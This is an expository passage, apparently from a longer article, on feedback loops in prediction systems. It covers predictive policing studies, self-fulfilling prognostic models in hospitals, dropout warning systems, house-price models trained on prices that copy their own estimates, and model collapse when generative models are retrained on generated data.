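The urn experiments took their data from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), the best-known study of this loop. Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland with an independent estimate of drug use, which they made by applying figures from the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in the 2010 police data, neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents were largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times more drug arrests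 than other areas.

They then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large US vendor, on these records for every day of 2011. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats crimes as if they could have aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate in grid square r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the square's background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past incident there, θ is the number of further incidents expected from each one, and ω is the speed at which the effect fades. The squares with the highest predictions would get extra patrols the next day. These patrols would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all the groups.

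That run shows a model reproducing a bias in its data, but it has no loop because the patrols did not affect the records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac increased the observed crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and added the extra crimes to its data. The gap between predictions for targeted squares and those for other squares widened over the year. The 20% was an assumption, so this run shows how the loop would work but not how strong it is in a real city.

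Motherboard reported that Oakland's police had turned predictive policing down, so the city was hypothetical in that sense too. PredPol objected that it does not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified terms. That does not fully answer the objection. Drug use rarely has a victim who calls the police, so officers have to find it themselves, whereas burglary victims often report the crime. The first premise of the runaway argument is therefore much more plausible for drug crime than for burglary.

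### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler, Short and colleagues tested this type of algorithm with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015). Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later analysed the arrests in Los Angeles (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018). The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, points out that PredPol's founders were among the researchers.

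The trial ran in three police divisions at various times between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Each map came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

Within the boxes, police made nearly twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days as on the analysts' days, 326 against 169 after an adjustment for the number of days. Reported crime in the boxes was also more than twice as high, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower. Total arrests in each division differed little between the two sets of days. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or within the boxes. But police made only 20 arrests of white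 people in the boxes on the analysts' days and 32 on the algorithm's, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The design could detect whether switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's map changed who was arrested that day. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it could not show whether both maps led to biased arrests. It also did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

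The test was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Days using the algorithm's maps and days using the analysts' maps took place in the same divisions and added to the same crime records. If patrols had distorted those records, the distortion could have affected both sets of later maps, and a comparison between them could have missed it. A better test would assign each district to a single method, keep the districts' records separate and follow them for years.

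The trial's effect on crime is also less certain than some summaries suggest. Brantingham and colleagues associate the algorithm's patrols with a 7.4% drop in crime and the analysts' patrols with a 3.5% drop, but say the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of evaluations, instead describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

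An experiment in Pittsburgh bears on the first premise. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite its finding that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, while about 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests. Such patrols add almost nothing to the arrest records. If they also prevent crime, the main loop is the balancing one through deterrence. However, a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime, so deterrence cannot be assumed.

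### Reports from the public

For most recorded crime, the public is a much larger source than patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes about 80% of reports to victims or witnesses and 6% to police at the scene. This weakens the feedback loop that runs through crime discovered by patrols, but reporting rates differ between places.

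Akpinar and colleagues simulated predictive policing in Bogotá, Colombia. In a 2014 survey, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime in the past half-year ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's districts, and the share of victims who had reported it ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers generated six years of simulated crime to match these rates and trained a PredPol-style model on the reported crimes. Each day, the model selected the 50 one-kilometre grid squares where it predicted the most crime.

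Usaquén had the most victims per resident and the lowest reporting rate. On average, the model gave it only 20% as many hot spots as it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126% as many as it should have had. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A moving average of past reports produced similar errors, so they came from the data and not the earthquake-style formula.

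Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the corrected predictions often put them in the wrong cells. Suppose two cells in Usaquén each have 10 crimes, and by chance residents report three in one and none in the other. Dividing by the district's rate of 0.13 gives estimates of 23 and 0. Correcting this error would take a separate survey of every small area.

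The Bogotá study has no feedback because its simulated patrols do not affect crime or reporting, though real patrols might. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research in which residents were more willing to report crime when they saw the police as just and legitimate. If neglect makes residents distrust the police, they report less crime and the model assigns their district even fewer patrols, creating a reinforcing loop. If heavy patrols cause the distrust, the drop in reports reduces patrols, creating a balancing loop.

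Low reporting is also hard to identify from police records alone. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's records with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern can justify a closer look, but according to the paper, it is not an estimate of the crime missing from the records.

### Both sources together in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulates police patrols and public crime reports in Baltimore. The simulation treats the city's recorded crimes as the true ones and replays 300 days, starting in January 2019. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the police detect each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 50% for one officer and 75% for two. In half of the eight scenarios, the public also reports 40%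 of crimes. Each day's detected and reported crimes help determine the next day's patrols.

The study compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight scenarios and generally spread patrols more fairly. However, inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios with PredPol. It also grew with hot-spot policing, in six scenarios when the method used one month of data and in three when it used a longer history, so a police department can have this kind of loop without predictive software.

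PredPol biased patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most scenarios when it used all crimes. The shift was less steady than in the urn model because the real pattern of crime kept changing. Semsar and colleagues did not include deterrence, and they gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which removes the problem found in Bogotá.

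### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Police still use these systems. Amnesty International UK, which published a critical report in February 2025, says that almost three-quarters of UK forces use technology to try to predict crime. It says one of them, West Midlands Police, has mapped predicted knife crime since 2021. The National Police Chiefs' Council told Computer Weekly that forces use a wide range of data and may concentrate resources where the most crime is reported. To the extent that the reports come from the public, this policy avoids the feedback loop caused by crime that police discover themselves, but it doesn't solve unequal reporting.

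R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, describes predictive policing at its most disciplined as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, with more mixed results in other uses. Some newer systems select people instead of places. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and give local police the names of drivers to pull over. If such a unit trained its model on the results of these stops, it would have the same problem as the bank, because it would have no results for drivers the police never stopped.

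Outsiders often cannot tell which data a police force uses. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, cites a new map of more than 70 AI tools used by police in England and Wales, including many for purposes other than crime prediction. The UK government plans a public registry that will give each tool's purpose, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them, according to its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). The factsheet does not mention training data, which a reader would need to tell whether a tool is trained on records from patrols it helped direct.

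## Loops in which predictions change the outcome

A bank never learns how refused applicants would have repaid, but a hospital usually finds out what happened to its patients. However, prognostic models in medicine estimate the chance of a future event, such as death or readmission, and staff may act on a prediction before the outcome occurs. The recorded outcome then depends partly on the prediction.

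### A forecast of death

Suppose 100 intensive care patients share an unusual combination of symptoms, and 40 of them would die with full treatment (these numbers are invented). A model wrongly gives each patient a 90% risk of death. The doctors conclude that further treatment is futile and switch to comfort care, and 90 patients die. The error has caused 50 deaths, but when the hospital checks the forecast, it appears accurate because those deaths raised the death rate to 90%. A model retrained on these records will predict 90% again.

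*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they never receive it. More of them die, and the retrained model lowers their predicted chance to 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't discover that these patients could now benefit.

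A prediction can also fulfil itself without changing who dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. In the first example, 50 patients died because of the prediction. Another 40 died after doctors withdrew treatment, but would have died anyway. The records don't show which patients belong to which group, so doctors cannot use the records to learn whether treatment would have helped.

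### A forecast of readmission

In other cases, the prediction leads to care that lowers the risk. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of readmission, which follow-up visits cut to 20%. The hospital offers visits to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, and retrains its model after each period using only that period's records.

| Period | Predicted risk | Follow-up visits | Actual readmissions |
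|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% |

Each retrained model correctly describes the previous period but makes wrong predictions for the period in which it is used. If the hospital had kept the first model, its predictions would have looked twice as high as they should be, but every patient would have received the visits.

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed a general version of this process, in which a higher score always leads to more intervention. They proved that with repeated retraining, the predictions can converge or end up alternating between two values, depending on how strongly the real risk responds to the score. For example, suppose intervention lowers the actual risk to 40% minus half the predicted risk. Successive predictions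 are then 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, approaching about 26.7%. If the actual risk is instead 40% minus the whole predicted risk, the predictions alternate between 40% and 0%.

If a model settles, it correctly predicts the risk that remains after staff have acted on its predictions. But Liley and colleagues show that using this score to allocate a limited budget for care does not, in general, prevent the most bad outcomes. They compare the problem to flu vaccination. A high risk of flu persuades people to get vaccinated, which lowers the measured risk, and someone who saw only the new figures might conclude that vaccination is unnecessary.

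They also describe a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions and identifies a drug as dangerous. Doctors take patients off the drug, fewer of them need emergency care, and the next score underestimates the danger. Scotland uses a score of this kind. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the problem in discussing the replacement of the tool's third version, because general practitioners could already see that version's scores and act on them.

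### Why an accurate model can do harm

Hospitals usually judge a prognostic model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients, and its calibration. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If a model is well calibrated, then, for instance, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the outcome.

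van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can keep or improve its AUC after deployment while the decisions based on it harm patients. Their main example is a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

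Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, and the model predicts exactly these rates. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so 60 patients in the first group still survive under the new policy. In the second group, which no longer gets treatment, only 20 survive, so 20 more patients die. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups has grown.

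The formal result has restrictive assumptions. Treatment, outcome and the patient feature each have two values. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Care therefore changes for only one of the two groups, and a rise in the AUC means the gap in outcomes between the groups has widened. Whether that is good depends on which group's care changed.

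| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | Change in care | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | Treat everyone | Poor-prognosis group loses treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Good prognosis | Treat no one | Good-prognosis group gains treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| High risk | Treat everyone | Low-risk group loses treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| High risk | Treat no one | High-risk group gains treatment | Harm | Benefit |

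The last row covers the ordinary case of a new preventive treatment. If it works, high-risk patients' outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients and the AUC falls, so a hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a useful model. A high AUC before deployment doesn't guarantee a good result, because the AUC doesn't measure whether the treatment helps the patients whose care changes.

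In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The table doesn't directly apply to real hospitals, where doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for reviewing models that a hospital has already deployed without a proper evaluation.

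Checking calibration would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. In the same two-group setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, its use has made no difference to outcomes. Either no one's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. A hospital that wants its model to improve care should therefore expect the model's calibration to shift after deployment.

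However, outside causes, such as sicker patients, can also shift calibration, and retraining hides the shift. In the radiotherapy example, the new model would predict 20% survival, pass the calibration test and support the same decision. The forecast of death is different because that model was badly calibrated before deployment, and deploying it made it look accurate. A test on older records, from patients who had received full treatment, could have exposed the error.

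### Simulations of retrained hospital models

Two groups of researchers have simulated retraining with real intensive care records. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used records of about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. When the model failed to predict a death, they left the outcome unchanged, assuming that the patient would have died even with treatment.

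Adam and colleagues initially set the model to raise a false alarm for 20% of survivors. In a group of 1,000 patients with 900 survivors, that is 180 false alarms. If doctors always trust the model, the records for the next round contain about 280 deaths instead of 100. After each round, the researchers retrained the model and reset its alarm threshold to give a 20% false alarm rate on the records collected so far. Because some of those records were wrong, the actual false alarm rate, measured on a separate set of unaltered cases, kept rising.

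In one test, the AUC stayed stable while false alarms increased. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but more and more of them scored above the threshold. In another test, retraining beat a model that was never updated when predictions did not affect the records, but did worse when they did. Retraining on only the latest year was among the worst options, though earlier research had recommended it for adapting to changes in hospital data.

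The rise was slower when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. It also helped to exclude from the new training data every patient who was predicted to die, and this worked better than two methods that tried to remove only the suspicious records. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and its assumption that a patient dies whenever doctors trust a false alarm is extreme.

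The second simulation mainly concerns predictions that help. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They varied the share of correct warnings that led staff to prevent a death, from 0% to 75%, and changed the recorded outcome to survival in each of those cases. To represent neglect, they also changed the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged to be safe.

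The retraining experiment used the Boston records, divided into ten periods, and updated the model after each one. The threshold was low enough to catch 90% of deaths. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no interventions, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 0.41 when 50% did. Most of the decline came in the first two or three rounds. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the readmission example.

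Some of this decline may not come from successful treatment. In a unit with 10% mortality where the model correctly clears half the survivors, a 1% rate of neglect changes about 4.5 records per 1,000 patients. Preventing 5% of the deaths that the model catches changes about as many. Vaid and colleagues nevertheless say that retraining impaired the model even with little or no neglect. Lower accuracy also doesn't mean that patients did worse, since each success in the simulation is a death prevented.

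One model can also damage another model's training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked in the simulation, 185 of these patients survived, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

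In a third experiment, both models ran at once, and acting on one model's prediction made the other's out of date. Each model made 23,053 predictions. When staff acted on 75% of correct warnings, about 5,800 of the kidney predictions and 7,000 of the mortality predictions became invalid. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals issue new predictions after every change in treatment and record which predictions staff have acted on. In their simulations, neither giving the model this information nor leaving patients whose predictions were acted on out of the training data fully restored its performance.

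Never retraining a model can also worsen its performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model for emergency departments on data from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875 without updates and 0.893 with retraining every six months.

### Evidence from deployed systems

The simulations combined real patients' records with an invented effect of the predictions. Researchers studying deployed systems can observe real effects, but often cannot identify what caused them. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months. The models and their thresholds stayed the same, so any change in their behaviour came from the conditions in which they ran. Those conditions include the models' own effects, but also new patients, staff and procedures.

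*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, reports that many deployment studies compare outcomes before and after a model is introduced and cannot fully attribute the difference to the model. Only a handful are trials that randomise whole groups of staff or patients. The review also reports that many AI early-warning systems have had no effect on mortality. If a system changes neither care nor outcomes, it cannot create this kind of loop. But average mortality could also stay the same if a system helps some patients and harms others.

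*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only two of 20 studies had evaluated a tool after its initial rollout. One of the two consisted of interviews with 16 clinicians about usability. To measure a complete loop, researchers would need to know which predictions staff saw, what they did in response, what would have happened otherwise, and how the next model changed.

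### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

An ordinary prognostic model predicts what will happen under the care patients usually get. When that care changes, the meaning of the prediction changes too. The proposed alternative, prediction under intervention, estimates the risk under a particular treatment. In the readmission example, the model would estimate a 40% risk without follow-up visits and 20% with them. Both numbers stay correct whether or not the hospital offers the visits, so retraining the model doesn't make its predictions oscillate. In the mortality example, the doctors would see a 40% risk of death with full treatment and 90% with comfort care.

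A model can also directly estimate the effect of treatment, which is the difference between a patient's risk with and without it. This can change who should get care first. Suppose visits reduce one patient's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 10%. The second patient benefits four times as much, despite having the lower initial risk. Balcarcel and colleagues criticise ordinary models for assuming that benefit rises or falls steadily with risk. In their example, ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, yet helpful for a stem-cell recipient whose risk of death is also high.

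The main objection to predicting patients' risks with and without a nurse's visit is that these risks are hard to learn from ordinary records. Suppose 100 frail patients have a readmission risk of 60%, which visits reduce to 30%, and 100 healthier patients have a risk of 20%, which visits reduce to 10%. Visiting everyone would then reduce the overall readmission rate from 40%, the rate with no visits, to 20%. But if nurses visit 80 of the frail patients and 20 of the healthier ones, 26% of the visited patients are readmitted, against 28% of the others. Visits appear to have little effect in these records because most of the visited patients were frail.

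If the records include frailty, the weighting method from the patrol example corrects for it and gives the right answers, 20% and 40%. If only the nurses knew who was frail, this correction is impossible. An analyst who uses ordinary records therefore has to assume that they include every important influence on both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is called no unobserved confounding, and the data alone cannot confirm it.

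A randomised trial avoids the assumption, but trials are expensive, slow and sometimes unethical. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a trial typically takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date. In 2016, for example, new international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, which would have disrupted any trial of a sepsis model then in progress.

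One reply is that doctors also make causal assumptions when they use ordinary models to choose treatments. A hospital that withholds ECMO from patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10% is assuming that ECMO wouldn't help them, and the prediction is no evidence of that. Prediction under intervention at least makes the assumption explicit. The hospital also doesn't always need to randomise the treatment itself. To find out whether a model improves care, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving some randomly chosen caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This tests the model's overall effect but doesn't by itself estimate the risk under each treatment.

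The reply is convincing for something like follow-up visits, which a hospital with too few nurses could fairly allocate at random. It is weaker for life support, where random withdrawal would be unacceptable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier futility decisions influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. But doctors may have continued treatment because those patients looked stronger, which brings back unobserved confounding.

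Balcarcel and colleagues accept ordinary predictions for assessing risk when the score doesn't influence treatment. For example, a surgeon might use a score only to tell a patient about the risks of an operation they have already agreed on.

### Forecasting accurately or steering the outcome

Schools make forecasts in order to change the outcome, whereas in the medical examples the change can look like a side effect that spoils the forecast. Many US school districts use early-warning systems to identify students who may not graduate, so that schools can help them. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that if the help works, the students graduate and the warnings look wrong. They distinguish forecasting, which aims to predict outcomes accurately, from steering, which aims to bring about better ones.

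Predicting accurately and improving outcomes can require opposite decisions. Suppose a student has a 55% chance of graduating without tutoring and a 90% chance with it, and the school tutors only students it labels "at risk". An "at risk" label would have a 90% chance of being wrong, because the student would be tutored and would probably graduate, while an "on track" label would have only a 45% chance of being wrong. A system that minimised its errors would therefore choose "on track", and the student would get no tutoring.

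The difference is in the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. Let y be 1 if the student graduates and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be the prediction. A forecaster minimises (ŷ − y)², while a school that cares only about graduation minimises 1 − y, which doesn't contain ŷ.

Kim and Perdomo propose learning a function p(x, ŷ), the probability of graduation for a student with features x if the school makes prediction or decision ŷ. In the example, p is 90% for "at risk" and 55% for "on track". The school can then choose the best decision for either aim, or for a mixture of the two, without training a new model. Kim and Perdomo prove that one model can do this for many loss functions, even if the true relation between decisions and outcomes is too complex to learn in full. Their method learns the model from data in which students receive decisions at random.

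The theory covers only cases where the decision changes the outcome but not the features. That assumption is reasonable when the features are a student's past test scores. It does not hold for the bank discussed earlier, whose refusals lower applicants' credit scores, or when people change their features to get a better decision.

Separating the estimate from the decision also helps with a dispute that Fybish and Susnjak take from Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, a prediction's effects can be good, while the "mitigation" view calls for counteracting them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values distort a model until people stop trusting it, and mitigation may give up real benefits. A school that reports both 55% and 90% can try to help a student graduate without exaggerating the student's risk to get them a tutor.

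Determining whether a prediction changed an outcome requires a record of who received help. Wisconsin ran a dropout warning system from 2012 to 2023 that used more than 40 features to score students. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. If a student with a high-risk score graduated, the state's data could not show whether the school had helped or the score had been wrong.

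Even with better records, individual scores might not be worthwhile. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that dropout depends largely on structural conditions. They question how much individual predictions add where inequality drives the outcomes, even if the predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists.

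## Loops in which outputs and user reactions become training data

When a hospital retrains a model on outcomes that the model's predictions altered, the data still record what happened to patients. Other systems train on prices that people copied from an earlier prediction, text that an earlier model wrote, or users' ratings of a model's answers. These data can agree with the model more and more closely while reflecting the world less accurately.

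### House prices copied from a model

Suppose a home would normally sell for $300,000, but a website estimates $330,000. The seller asks for that price, and the buyer, who has seen the same estimate, pays it. When the website adds the sale to its data, it records an error of zero, even though its estimate was $30,000 too high.

*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates this process with the Boston house price dataset. Each user adopts the model's estimate with probability p, called usage, and otherwise pays the real price from the dataset. The logarithm of an adopted price comes from a normal distribution centred on the prediction, with variance sσ², where σ² is the model's mean squared error in its latest test. The parameter s is called adherence, although a lower s means that users follow the estimate more closely.

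The simulation starts with 30% of the homes. Each new sale replaces the oldest record in the data. After a fixed number of sales (20 in the published examples), the model is retrained on 75% of the current records and tested on the other 25%. The test score is R², the share of the variation in prices that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect.

In Khritankov's main examples, R² climbed towards 1, although the model had learned nothing new about what homes were worth. The homes in the test were new to the model, but its estimates had influenced their prices. The score rose faster when more users adopted the estimates. When fewer than half did, it sometimes stayed below 1 or fell. A simple linear model started with a lower score than a more flexible one built from decision trees, but overtook it after several rounds. A company that used this test to choose between them could therefore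 pick the one that had been worse at predicting real prices.

Khritankov kept users' reliance on the estimates fixed. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents an economic model in which reliance depends on how accurate the algorithm appears. The algorithm's estimate of its own error is too low, so sellers rely on it too much, and their sales become its next training data. In equilibrium, sale prices can be unrelated to what buyers would have wanted to pay without the algorithm.

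### The long-run distribution of errors

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) develops a more general theory of this process. An error is the recorded outcome minus the prediction, and fₜ is the probability density of the errors at step t. A mapping Dₜ combines everything that happens in one step, from sampling and training to the users' responses, so that fₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(fₜ).

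Their main theorem requires an upper bound on the density. In one dimension, there must be a fixed integrable function g and a sequence of non-negative numbers ψₜ such that, at every step,

fₜ(x) ≤ ψₜ |g(ψₜx)|.

As ψₜ rises, the bound becomes taller and narrower. If ψₜ grows without limit, the distribution of errors shrinks to a spike at zero. If ψₜ falls to zero, the errors spread out and the probability of finding one in any fixed range tends to zero. For example, if ψₜ = t and the distribution keeps its shape, the errors at step 10 have a tenth of the spread they had at step 1, and a hundredth of the variance.

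A spike at zero doesn't mean that the predictions have become correct, because the theorem compares them with recorded prices. In a system like Khritankov's, most of those prices may be copies of earlier predictions.

A simplified calculation shows how usage and adherence affect the outcome. Suppose that the predictions stay fixed, that real prices vary around them with variance v₀, and that new sales replace every record between one retraining and the next. If the last test measured an error variance of v, the next will measure

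psv + (1 − p)v₀.

The table starts with a variance of 100.

| Usage p | Adherence s | Measured variance in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 300, 900, 2,700 and so on |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 99, then almost constant |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 51, 41, then settling at 38 |

Veprikov and colleagues simulated the settings in the first three rows. The errors shrank towards zero in the first, spread without limit in the second and hardly changed in the third. The theorem's two limits do not cover the last row, where the measured variance falls but stays above zero because 30% of users ignore the estimates. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so the company would still underestimate it by almost 40%.

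The simulations use 2,000 synthetic records and two ways of updating the training data. In the sliding-window version, the model starts with 600 records, and each new record replaces the oldest one until no new records remain after 1,400 steps. In the sampling version, the model starts with all 2,000. Each step picks one record and may replace its outcome with a user's response to the latest prediction, so the simulation can run indefinitely.

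The difference matters for forecasting because the sampling version applies the same rule at every step. If the distribution of errors also keeps its shape, ψₜ must equal aᵗ for some constant a, and researchers can extrapolate from a short run. In the sliding-window version, the behaviour changed at around step 600, once all the original records had left the window. The sampling version followed the predicted pattern only partly, because in most tests with full adoption and s = 0, the rate of change shifted partway through. Veprikov and colleagues tested only linear models on two synthetic datasets, so the theory still needs testing on real users.

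### Refitting a distribution to its own samples

Generative models, such as language models and image generators, learn a distribution from examples and produce new samples from it. People publish some of these samples online, where developers collect them along with human work to train the next model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the degeneration that can follow "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

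The normal, or Gaussian, distribution gives the simplest example. Draw n samples, calculate their mean and variance, draw n new samples from the normal distribution with those values, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/n. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, derive the same factor for the first fit. If the original variance is σ², the expected variance after k generations is

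(1 − 1/n)ᵏσ².

With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias but does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1, although its expected value stays constant. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor with an average of 1. Suppose this factor were either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. One rise and one fall would leave 75% of the original variance, so most long runs would shrink, while a few would grow enough to keep the average constant. In the example with 100 samples and 100 generations, the median variance is about 36% of the original with the unbiased estimate. With the biased estimate, the median is about 13% and the mean about 37%.

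*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses this case to argue that average error can be a poor measure of collapse, because the average covers infinitely many hypothetical sequences of models, while developers train only a few.

Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations until collapse, when the variance disappears, grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, n. They also analyse a language reduced to word frequencies. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, the probability that it survives k generations is at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). For 10 generations, this lower bound is 9.5% for a word that occurred once and more than 99.99% for one that occurred 100 times.

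### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with an experiment published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on the standard text dataset wikitext2 (that is, they continued its training on that text). They then gave the model the training text in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had it generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They used the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, to train the next generation of the model.

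In one experiment, later generations of a language model trained only on generated text. Their perplexity on real text rose, meaning that they predicted it less well. The loss of performance was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. Later models wrote more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first generations wrote about architecture, but the fifth mentioned translation into more than 100 languages.

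Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which may explain part of the narrowing. Beam search looks for the most probable continuations, so it tends to leave out unusual ones even in a single generation.

Whether the experiment shows collapse also depends on the definition. In *Position*, a paper on the use of the term, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. They also looked at an earlier version of the same study, in which perplexity rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. This was a collapse under a definition that counts the appearance of text the original model would never have written, but not under one that requires error to grow without limit.

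### Replacing or accumulating data

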